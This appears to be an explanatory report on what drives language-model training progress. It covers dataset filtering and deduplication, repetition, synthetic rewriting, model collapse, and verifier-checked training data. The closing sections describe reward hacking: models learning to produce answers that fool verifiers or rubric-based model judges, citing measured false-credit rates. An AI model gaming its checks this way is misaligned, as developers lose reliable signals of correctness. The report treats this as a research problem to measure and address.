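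The speedrun figure probably overstates useful progress, though. Contestants have tuned their code against the same target for almost two years, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. But Gundlach finds similar gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the usual size, so the gains don't come only from tricks that work in small models.

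A better training recipe can also partly make up for a shortage of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the supply at 200 million tokens and let compute grow without limit. Stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, made the data go 2.29 times as far. Combining this with ensembles, in which several models make predictions together, raised the figure to 5.17. These savings in text require extra compute, so they aren't directly comparable to the grid study's multipliers.

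### Changing only the text

Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small chatbots cheaply, offers a small but clean example of the reverse. Its leaderboard records how long eight H100 chips take to match GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. Two changes to the recipe in early 2026 cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76. In March, switching the dataset to Nvidia's ClimbMix cut it to 2.02 hours, the largest improvement on the board since the first entry. The new dataset thus made training about 1.37 times as fast, compared with 1.10 times for the two recipe changes together. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of ClimbMix, since the model trained on it beat GPT-2 by a smaller margin. Karpathy reported on Hacker News that an automated search for improvements to the recipe had later cut the time from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

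Gundlach uses Karpathy's earlier reproductions of GPT-2 to argue against the view that most progress comes from improvements in data. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Gundlach assumes the original was trained on about 100 billion tokens, so the reproduction needed 3 to 4 times fewer. For the smallest GPT-2, the reproduction needed about 10 times fewer. But OpenAI probably trained the original models on many passes over a small dataset and chose a poor balance between model size and amount of text. After allowing for both, Gundlach thinks better text alone reduced the tokens needed by a factor of only 2 to 4.

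The grid study avoids both problems. The team chose a good model size for each collection, and at the largest budget a model would train on about 6 billion of OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens, without repeating any. The study still measured a 12-fold gain from data. Gundlach's correction therefore can't explain that gain, although the tests used might. Karpathy's comparisons rest on HellaSwag alone, and Gundlach is more sympathetic to the data explanation for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

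The choice between loss and test scores may also explain why Gundlach and colleagues attribute no more than a factor of 3 to data, since their own experiments measured loss on pretraining text. A comment on their work, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, points out that better data seems especially likely to improve performance on practical tasks. A filter that favours clear explanations of science could raise exam scores considerably without making the model much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

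OLMES may understate the gain from data compared with some other tests. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, by Ai2 researchers, looked at how models with a billion parameters responded to a switch from an older data mix to a newer one. Scores on tests based on OLMES seemed to change much less than scores on the tests used by the creators of the newer mix. This is some evidence against the concern that OLMES overstates the gain from new data because people who build text filters often check them against similar tests. The grid team expects that a test of coding or problem-solving would give very different multipliers again.

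### From small models to large ones

The largest run in the grid study used 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 30,000 times as much, and current leading models use far more. Even among small models, a ranking at one size only partly predicts the ranking at a larger size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) used a fixed recipe to train 1,050 models on 25 data collections, with up to a billion parameters and 7 × 10^20 FLOP per model. When they compared two collections, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at a billion about 80% of the time.

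Part of the remaining 20% is noise. Magnusson and colleagues found that, at the largest model size, changing only the random seed could make accuracy on most tests vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Similar noise could affect the grid study, which uses the same ten tests on smaller models. In that study, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beats GPT-2's at every budget except the largest, where GPT-2's wins. The study's team suspects that noise caused this reversal, because NeoX still has the lower loss on FineWeb-Edu.

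The team thinks better text might matter less for large models. Junk takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb almost everything and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large training run would have to repeat dozens of times. The earlier finding that larger runs do best with looser filters fits this argument.

But the newer collections are also much bigger, and the grid study hardly tests that advantage. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would use up OpenWebText at about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, just above the study's largest budget. Beyond that point, training would have to repeat the 2019 text but not the 2025 text, so the measured gain from data could rise with scale even if the gain from quality falls. The team expects The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in large runs because it is larger.

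Recipes may gain even more from scale. The team warns against concluding that model research mattered little, because it thinks that research mainly made larger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and chips spend more time waiting for data. Mixture-of-experts designs, better placement of the layers that keep a network's internal values in range, and faster attention code all reduce these problems. Most of these changes help little or not at all in a run of 300 million parameters, where the problems they address are minor or absent.

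*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how statistics can miss the engineering work needed to use larger clusters efficiently. Suppose a company's clusters grow every year while it keeps using the same percentage of its chips' peak speed. An outsider would record rapid growth in compute and no progress in software, although engineers had to work hard to keep the percentage from falling. By the same reasoning, an experiment that gives every recipe the same small budget doesn't measure whether a recipe can use a budget a million times larger.

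This may partly explain why the joint gain of 1.57 times a year is only about half the 3 times a year that the team takes from Ho's work. Some gains probably appear only in large runs or long documents, and others reduce the compute needed to run a finished model but not the compute needed to train it. The study also leaves out synthetic text and expert-written material, which Millidge thinks account for much of the recent progress. It leaves out post-training too, and the team says reinforcement learning has produced so many of the gains of the past two years that pretraining isn't the most important question for overall progress.

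The study is good evidence that better selection of public web text raised small models' scores on easy exams more than the published recipe changes did, but it is weak evidence about how much data explains the abilities of the leading models in 2026.

### A test for frontier models

A stronger experiment could have far fewer cells. It could start with the four Millidge proposed, which use an old and a new training recipe, each on old and new text. Experimenters would repeat all four at several training budgets, up to roughly Olmo 3's, to see whether the gain from the data or the recipe grows. They would need to tune both recipes equally well, because a poorly tuned old recipe would make the new one look better than it is.

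OpenWebText's small size is a problem, because a model would have to read it about 650 times to train on as many tokens as Olmo 3 did. To separate the effects of quality and quantity, experimenters would have to apply an old style of filtering to a modern crawl and compare the result with an equally large modern selection. They could also include the original OpenWebText as a third dataset to show how much quantity contributes.

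Synthetic text needs a separate comparison that counts the compute used to produce it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses a fixed Olmo 3 recipe to compare repeating a limited supply of text with paraphrasing it. But its measure of training compute leaves out the compute used to write the paraphrases, on the grounds that this can happen outside the training run. That is reasonable for someone who already has the paraphrases, but when measuring software progress, it is the same flaw as leaving out the teacher's compute in distillation.

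Experimenters could build a similar grid for post-training by starting from one pretrained model and combining older and newer training methods with older and newer sets of demonstrations, tasks and graders. They would then test the resulting models on coding, long office tasks and research problems written after all the training data was fixed, so that none of the data could have been tuned to them.

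Training the larger Olmo 3 model, excluding post-training, took about 1.2 million H100-hours. Four runs of that size would cost around $14 million at $3 an hour, not counting tuning or repeated seeds. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100-hours for their whole set of small models, so the four runs are beyond most academic budgets. A leading AI company could easily afford them and already owns the private datasets that outsiders would need.

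## How AI systems filter and rewrite text for pretraining

Most public text collections come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages growing since 2007. Much of it is menus, advertisements, spam and copies of the same pages, so developers have to decide what to keep. Language models now make many of those decisions. They also rewrite pages and write new text, which matters more as the amount of text used in the largest training runs approaches the amount on the public web.

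### Extracting and deduplicating web pages

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, turned 96 snapshots of this archive into FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens. To test each processing step, the researchers trained small models on text with and without that step and compared the models' scores.

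The first step is to extract readable text from the code of each web page. Common Crawl supplies its own text version, but it keeps a lot of menus and boilerplate, and models trained on a fresh extraction did better. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that better extraction alone added at least 2.5 points to a model's average over 22 tests. After extraction, the FineWeb team removed adult sites, non-English pages and pages with too much repeated text, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

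To find near-copies, the team used a method called MinHash. A program computes 112 numerical fingerprints from the five-word sequences in each page and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction s of their five-word sequences, the chance of this is:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program catches about 77% of pairs with 75% overlap and about 5% of pairs with 50% overlap.

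Removing more duplicates didn't always help. When the team removed them across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and models trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that was kept was worse for training than the 90% that was removed. The kept pages had no copy in later snapshots, and many were advertisements or keyword lists. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

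Finally, the team compared good and bad text on more than 50 simple statistics and chose new filtering rules, one of which drops pages where few lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

### Training a filter on a model's ratings

Rules about punctuation can't separate a clear explanation of photosynthesis from a well-punctuated sales page. A large language model can, but it would cost too much to run on everything. For a model with 70 billion parameters, reading 15 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or well over a million hours on an H100 chip at typical speeds. The FineWeb team used a large model to train a much cheaper one instead:

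1. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, rated 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt asked it to focus on school-level knowledge, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages.
2. The team trained a small classifier to predict these ratings.
3. The classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 H100-hours.
4. The team tried several cut-off scores, trained models on the results, and chose to keep pages that scored at least 3.

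The resulting collection, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU after training on 350 billion tokens from it, compared with 33% for the same model trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The filter also shifted the subject matter towards education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on the filtered text was worse at predicting posts on Reddit and 4chan.

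Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments on text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, using a fixed training recipe at each model size. Their best filter was fastText, a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from good examples, which were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It helped them select DCLM-Baseline, a collection of 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on this text scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. In otherwise similar runs, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on details of the filtering model. Human judgments of quality were of limited use.

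A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily pick better training text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, fastText was about 75% accurate and a small language model was 82% accurate, yet the text fastText chose was at least as good for training. The paper doesn't explain why.

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reduced the computing time needed to test training data. Training a billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100-hours. They instead gave a nearly trained model another 10 billion tokens, 30% of them from the text they wanted to judge. This took about 110 H100-hours, so they could test many sets of good examples before training a filter on them. In full training runs, models trained on ordinary FineWeb averaged 42.3 on nine English tests, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 for Ultra-FineWeb.

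They also repeated the cycle, using each classifier's choices to train the next. The first classifier's selection gave an average of 44.8, the second's 45.9 and the third's 45.7. The team concluded that improvement depended mostly on the original examples. Keeping only pages that several classifiers agreed on raised the average to 46.3.

### Why automated researchers could do this work

Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test different selections of text seems right for filtering, because small training runs use little compute and predict the results of large ones fairly well. In Li and colleagues' setup, the smallest run takes 26 H100-hours and training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 3,700, about 140 times as much. Across ten ways of curating the text, results from the smallest runs had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the 7-billion-parameter models. For models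 with 1.4 billion parameters, which take 240 H100-hours to train, the correlation was 0.96.

The method also transfers easily to new languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German version in which a Llama model rated 500,000 pages for coherence and information value as well as educational quality. The main work was writing new prompts and checking which model gave the best ratings.

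People still have to decide which abilities the training text should improve. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on the exam-style benchmarks MMLU and ARC, while models trained on DCLM's text did better on tests of everyday common sense. The developers tried several mixtures and settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, which kept most of the advantages of both. An automated search could have found that ratio, but someone would have had to decide how much weight to give common sense relative to exam knowledge.

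### Where small experiments mislead

A correlation across ten very different methods is less reassuring when choosing between two good filters of similar quality. Magnusson and colleagues found that small runs picked the better of two collections only about 80% of the time. Training length can also change the result. Wang and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and two other tests after 380 billion.

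One cause is repetition. Suppose half of a training mixture is WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, and the other half comes from an almost unlimited supply of web pages. A trial run of 1 billion tokens goes through the WikiText articles about four times. A full run of 16 billion tokens goes through them 68 times, and by then the model may be memorising them. A developer who chose the mixture based on the trial would therefore use far too much WikiText.

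Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues correct for this in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) by shrinking the small collection along with the trial. In the example, the trial would use only a sixteenth of WikiText, so it would also repeat that text 68 times. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, one such trial came within 10 percentage points of the best share of web text, while an ordinary trial of the same length missed by 85 points. Developers can also extrapolate from several ordinary trials of increasing length, but matching this accuracy took two to four of them, and four used 94% as many tokens as the full run. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, a single corrected trial did worse than an ordinary one. The team judged the mixtures only by how well models predicted text like the small collection, which is a narrow goal for a general model.

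The best filter may also become looser as compute grows. The earlier results from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP fit a formula in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*:

F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

F is the percentage of text to keep and C is training compute. F reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than the largest current runs use. This doesn't show that leading labs should stop filtering, because the formula comes from much smaller runs on an already cleaned collection, and F rose more gradually with compute when model size was fixed. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for noise and suggests that the disagreement comes from extrapolation.

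Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested training without a filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models on all six datasets until more training stopped helping. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the whole sample, including the foreign languages and spam. These larger models also benefited from extra pages with the words in random order. Shuffled pages still have "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model seems able to learn from that without getting worse at ordinary sentences.

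These results apply when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so models had to train on the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text from one standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less. Until labs have much more compute, filtering should still help, though probably with looser filters than those that work best in small experiments.

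### Filtering harder or repeating more

To measure the cost of the repetition that strict filters cause in long runs, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Beyond about four passes, the value of rereading fell steadily. They fitted this formula:

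D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. D′ never exceeds 16 times U, no matter how many passes are made over the text.

In FineWeb, for example, a cut-off of 2 on the educational scale leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion for a cut-off of 3, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The table applies the formula to training runs of 15 trillion and 60 trillion tokens.

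| Text kept | Passes in a 15-trillion run | Equivalent fresh text | Passes in a 60-trillion run | Equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb, 15 trillion | 1 | 15.0 trillion | 4 | 55.8 trillion |
| Score of 2 or more, 5.4 trillion | 2.8 | 14.5 trillion | 11.1 | 45.1 trillion |
| Score of 3 or more, 1.3 trillion | 11.5 | 11.1 trillion | 46.2 | 19.8 trillion |

The strict filter is worthwhile in the shorter run if each of its tokens is about 1.3 times as useful as a token from the looser selection, and in the longer run if each is about 2.3 times as useful. A developer who chose the filter with a short trial of 100 billion tokens would miss this higher threshold, because the trial doesn't repeat either selection.

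The formula is probably too generous to heavy repetition. In experiments by Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, about a quarter of the models for which they could make the comparison did worse after several passes than after one. The formula can't produce that result, since D′ never falls as R rises. They measured the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

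R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of tokens in the run and N is the number of parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach this point after about six passes. With the strict filter in the table, the run needs 11.5 passes, so by this measure the filtered text is worth less than about 8 trillion fresh tokens, instead of 11 trillion. This estimate extrapolates a long way, because the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters.

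In all of Chai and Xiong's runs, tokens in a second pass over the training text were worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh ones. But with a fixed supply of text, the best number of passes fell as models got larger, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating one block of text several times in a row was much worse than spreading the repeats through training.

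Developers can also add other kinds of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the effective supply of training data, even when they tested models only on ordinary language.

### How much public text is left

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the text available on the internet totals 200 to 500 trillion tokens. The estimate comes from Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI, who projected in 2024 that training sets would reach the size of the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. In an earlier version of their work, which Muennighoff and colleagues cite, they projected that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. They moved to later dates partly because filtered web pages turned out to work about as well as books and other curated sources, and because models can be trained on the same text several times.

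The supply of good text is much smaller than the total, so whether text has "run out" depends on how strict the filter is. Mohri and colleagues use 600 training tokens per parameter as a current ratio, which they take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a standard 50-billion-parameter model would need 30 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues' pool of 240 trillion tokens is easily large enough. A moderate filter that keeps 13% of the pool leaves about 31 trillion, just enough for one pass. With DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens, the model would need about eight passes over the data.

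Developers will probably run short of high-quality text gradually. As models grow, they can loosen the filter and train on the same text a few more times, but each step yields a little less than the one before. Forethought thinks that limited high-quality text was already slowing progress in 2025, but that other methods, such as reinforcement learning, kept the overall pace up. The figures leave out private text, such as emails and company documents, which most developers can't use freely.

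### Rewriting pages and writing new ones

A filter has to discard a badly written page even if it contains a useful fact, but a language model can rewrite the page and keep the fact. Developers typically prompt the model for an encyclopedia-style version, a simpler explanation, or questions and answers based on the page. Nvidia used this method for Nemotron-CC, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes how Nvidia split pages by quality, rewrote the worst ones once to clean them up, and rewrote the best ones in five styles to get more use out of them.

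Training a model on several rewritings of a good page can work better than repeating the original. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tested this on factual text for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A model trained on the original text ten times correctly answered 23.8% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, while a model trained once on each of ten rewritings correctly answered 28.9%.

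Developers can also expand a small corpus into a much larger one. In the 2024 paper *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Zitong Yang and colleagues started with 265 books and articles containing 1.3 million tokens. Their program, EntiGraph, had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how pairs and triples of them were related, which produced 455 million tokens. Llama 3 8B answered 39% of questions about the texts correctly before any extra training, 38% after training on the originals, and 56% after training on the expanded version. Training on ordinary paraphrases raised the score only to 43%, so most of the gain came from describing the connections.

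Models can also write training data without a source text. For *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Microsoft researchers used GPT-3.5 to write about a billion tokens of Python textbooks and exercises. They varied the topic and intended reader in the prompts because textbooks written by a model tend to sound alike. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this text and 6 billion tokens of filtered code from the web, solved about half the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. Some much larger models of the time did worse. However, a general model needs far more variety than programming material provides.

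The best evidence on mixtures comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (October 2025), for which Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. With a large supply of training text, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast. Training only on textbook-style text gave a clearly higher loss in many subjects. The best share of rewritten pages settled at around 30%, and models larger than about 8 billion parameters were not necessarily better at writing them. Forethought also noted in September 2026 that purely synthetic text often does worse than mixtures that keep some human writing.

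These speed-ups usually leave out the compute used to write the text, a flaw discussed in the last section. How much this matters depends on the size of the model being trained. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10^10 FLOP to read one token and write another. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so writing the text nearly doubles the total compute. For a model with 400 billion parameters, training takes 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, and writing the text adds little more than 1%. Rewriting therefore adds little compute to the largest training runs, unless the developer discards most of the output or needs a very large model to write it.

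### Model collapse

If models write more and more of the text that later models learn from, errors could accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in a widely cited 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new set of articles, trained the next model on those, and repeated this over several generations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

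Rare facts disappear first when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain village, and each model generates a million pages for the next. Even if a model has learned the true frequency, there is a 37% chance that none of its pages mentions the village. If that happens, the next model never learns about the village and can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent. If a model instead mentions the village too often, the overcount can shrink again in later generations.

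The same thing happens when you draw n values from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by the standard method, and repeat. Each round multiplies the expected variance, a measure of spread, by 1 − 1/n. With 100 values per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original. Real models add further errors because they can't represent every pattern in the text and training doesn't find the best possible weights.

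This chain of models is a much harsher test than normal practice, since each model trains only on the previous one's output. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly, because the original text reintroduced the rare facts each time.

Developers also tend to add new text to their collections without throwing the old text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model where each generation replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times the error after one. If each generation adds its data to the pile, the new errors make up a shrinking share of the total, and the error grows as:

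1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The same pattern appeared in small language models, which got worse when synthetic text replaced the old text but not when it was added to it. The result assumes that developers keep training on all the accumulated text. If they train on a fixed number of tokens while the synthetic share keeps growing, human text will still become rare.

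Developers can also select which outputs to keep. If a filter favours correct and varied text, the next model learns from text that is better than the previous model's average output. A poor filter can make the data worse, for instance by keeping only the most typical answers, so that rare ones disappear even faster.

Rewriting web pages carries less risk than generating text from scratch, because each rewrite is based on a page written by a human. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse from rewritten pages in a single round of training, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. Developers have less control over the web, where AI-written pages are becoming more common. Mohri and colleagues avoided most AI-written pages by using pages from before 2023, and they consider it unclear whether AI-written pages will do harm.

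### Where the new information comes from

A model can't learn anything new just by reading its own unselected output. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x. Training on x moves each weight θ in the direction that makes x more likely, which is the slope of log p(x) with respect to θ. Averaged over everything the model might write, that slope is:

Σ p(x) × ∂log p(x)/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ p(x) = 0

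When a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own output, the updates to its weights average to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and changing a weight can't change that total. Only random sampling error is left to change the model, and this error causes collapse. Useful synthetic text therefore has to contain something that the model in training lacks.

What a model learns from synthetic text often comes from the source page or from a stronger model that wrote the text. EntiGraph's results suggest that the source can matter more. GPT-4, which wrote the synthetic text, correctly answered about 51% of questions about a set of books without access to them. The much smaller Llama model reached 56% after training on GPT-4's text, so at least some of its new knowledge must have come from the books. But training Llama directly on the books hadn't helped, even though they contained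 everything it needed to know.

The extra text seems to make information easier to learn. A model trained on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but it learns the answer more reliably if another page gives the fact in reverse. Writing that page uses computation to make explicit what the first page implied. Similarly, a model that spends a long time on a mathematics problem may write a solution it couldn't have produced immediately, and a later model can learn to produce that solution quickly.

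A conclusion that a model draws from a page may be false, because the model can misread the page or invent a connection. Fluent writing makes such errors harder to filter out. A classifier trained on ratings of educational value mostly recognises pages that look like good explanations, and a confidently written mistake may look like one too. A model can go reliably beyond its sources only if something outside it rejects wrong answers, such as a program that runs the code or a proof checker that examines each step.

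## How generated answers are checked before training

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and AI developers use this difference to make training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a verifier accepts some of the attempts, and the model trains on those. The verifier can be a proof checker, a program that runs tests, or another model. If it accepts a larger share of the right attempts than of the wrong ones, the accepted attempts are right more often than the model's attempts overall.

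### Learning from the attempts that pass

In rejection sampling, the simplest version, the developer throws away every attempt that scores below a threshold and trains the model to imitate the rest. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works only if the attempts vary in quality. If the model always gives the same answer, the verifier has no better attempts to select.

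The last section showed that when a model trains on unselected samples of its own output, the updates to its weights average to zero. Selection changes that. Let a(x) be 1 if the verifier accepts the text x and 0 if it doesn't. The average update to a weight θ is then:

Σ p(x) × a(x) × ∂log p(x)/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ p(x) × a(x)

The sum on the right is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Training on accepted attempts therefore moves every weight in the direction that raises the pass rate. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the model learns to produce those too.

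Reinforcement learning uses the rejected attempts too. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each attempt's score r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so all the values are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that the model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it most needs to learn from such problems.

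Rejection sampling is a simple case of iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Amplification means getting a better answer from a model by using more computation, such as by letting it reason longer, choosing among many attempts, or having several copies work on parts of the problem. Distillation means training the model to give that better answer without the extra computation. The developer then amplifies the new model and repeats the cycle. AlphaZero learned chess similarly. Its network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network was trained to predict the search's choices.

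Forethought expects AI systems to use this approach to write better demonstrations than any they have trained on, though it would take a lot of scarce compute. The cycle helps only if the slow answer is better than the quick one. A model that thinks for an hour about a legal question may just build a longer argument on an early mistake.

### Why harder problems need better verifiers

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 180 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted data is right, up from 20% before checking.

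If the problems are harder and only 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, the same verifier accepts 9 of the right attempts and 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Only about 8% of the accepted data is then right, so a developer who trained on it would mostly be teaching the model mistakes.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds that an accepted attempt is right = odds before checking × (a / b)

Here a is the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of wrong ones. This verifier multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by 9. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, so 69% of accepted attempts are right, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 11, or about 8%. Accepting every right attempt would raise that 8% only to 9%. Getting back to 69% requires cutting false acceptances from 10% to about 0.4%. Verifiers therefore have to improve as problems get harder, mainly by rejecting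 more wrong attempts.

A second verifier can help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 45% of the attempts that passed both would be right. But verifiers often make the same mistakes, especially if both are language models.

### Proof checkers, tests and known answers

Proof checkers are the most reliable verifiers. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes seconds, even for a proof that might take a mathematician years to find, and that the checker doesn't become less reliable as models improve. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematics problems that software had translated into formal statements. But a proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement means the same as the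 original question. If a translation error makes the problem trivial, a valid proof of it teaches the model little. Most subjects also have no formal language to translate into.

For code, the usual verifier is a set of tests. A model is very unlikely to pass a full set by guessing, but a program that passes can still fail in a situation the tests don't cover, or be impossible for anyone else to maintain. Programs can also check some mathematical answers directly. In Countdown puzzles, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 7 + 8 = 29, and a program can check the answer by doing the arithmetic. Finding the integral of a function is hard, but a program can check a proposed one by calculating values at a few points.

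Developers can also compare the model's final answer with a known one, but this misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. This suggests that the model can reason soundly about most of these problems, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted solutions were sound. A model that trains on them also learns from the unsound ones.

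*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a different test, in which a second model sees only the reasoning and tries to work out which answer it supports. The paper concludes that rewarding right answers isn't enough to produce reasoning that others can check.

Guessing is a bigger problem with multiple-choice questions, which are one way to extend the method beyond mathematics and code. If a model knows 1% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it gets about 26% right, and only about one in 26 of those correct answers reflects knowledge. He and colleagues describe Nemotron-CrossThink, a project that turned web questions about law, physics and social science into multiple-choice problems. They also describe rewarding a model for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text after reasoning about it, so that almost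 any document can supply the correct answers.

### Rubrics and model judges

Most medical advice and most writing can't be checked against a single right answer, so many researchers now use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each question. A model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. Models can also write the rubrics.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested how well this works in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using automatically generated rubrics for about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the judge. They then compared the judge's decisions with those of three leading models.

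Before this training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited the answer in about 10% of its medical decisions and 20% of its science decisions. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in about 5% of its decisions in both subjects. These are shares of all decisions, so the error rates on criteria that the answers failed to meet must be higher, and far above the 0.4% in the example.

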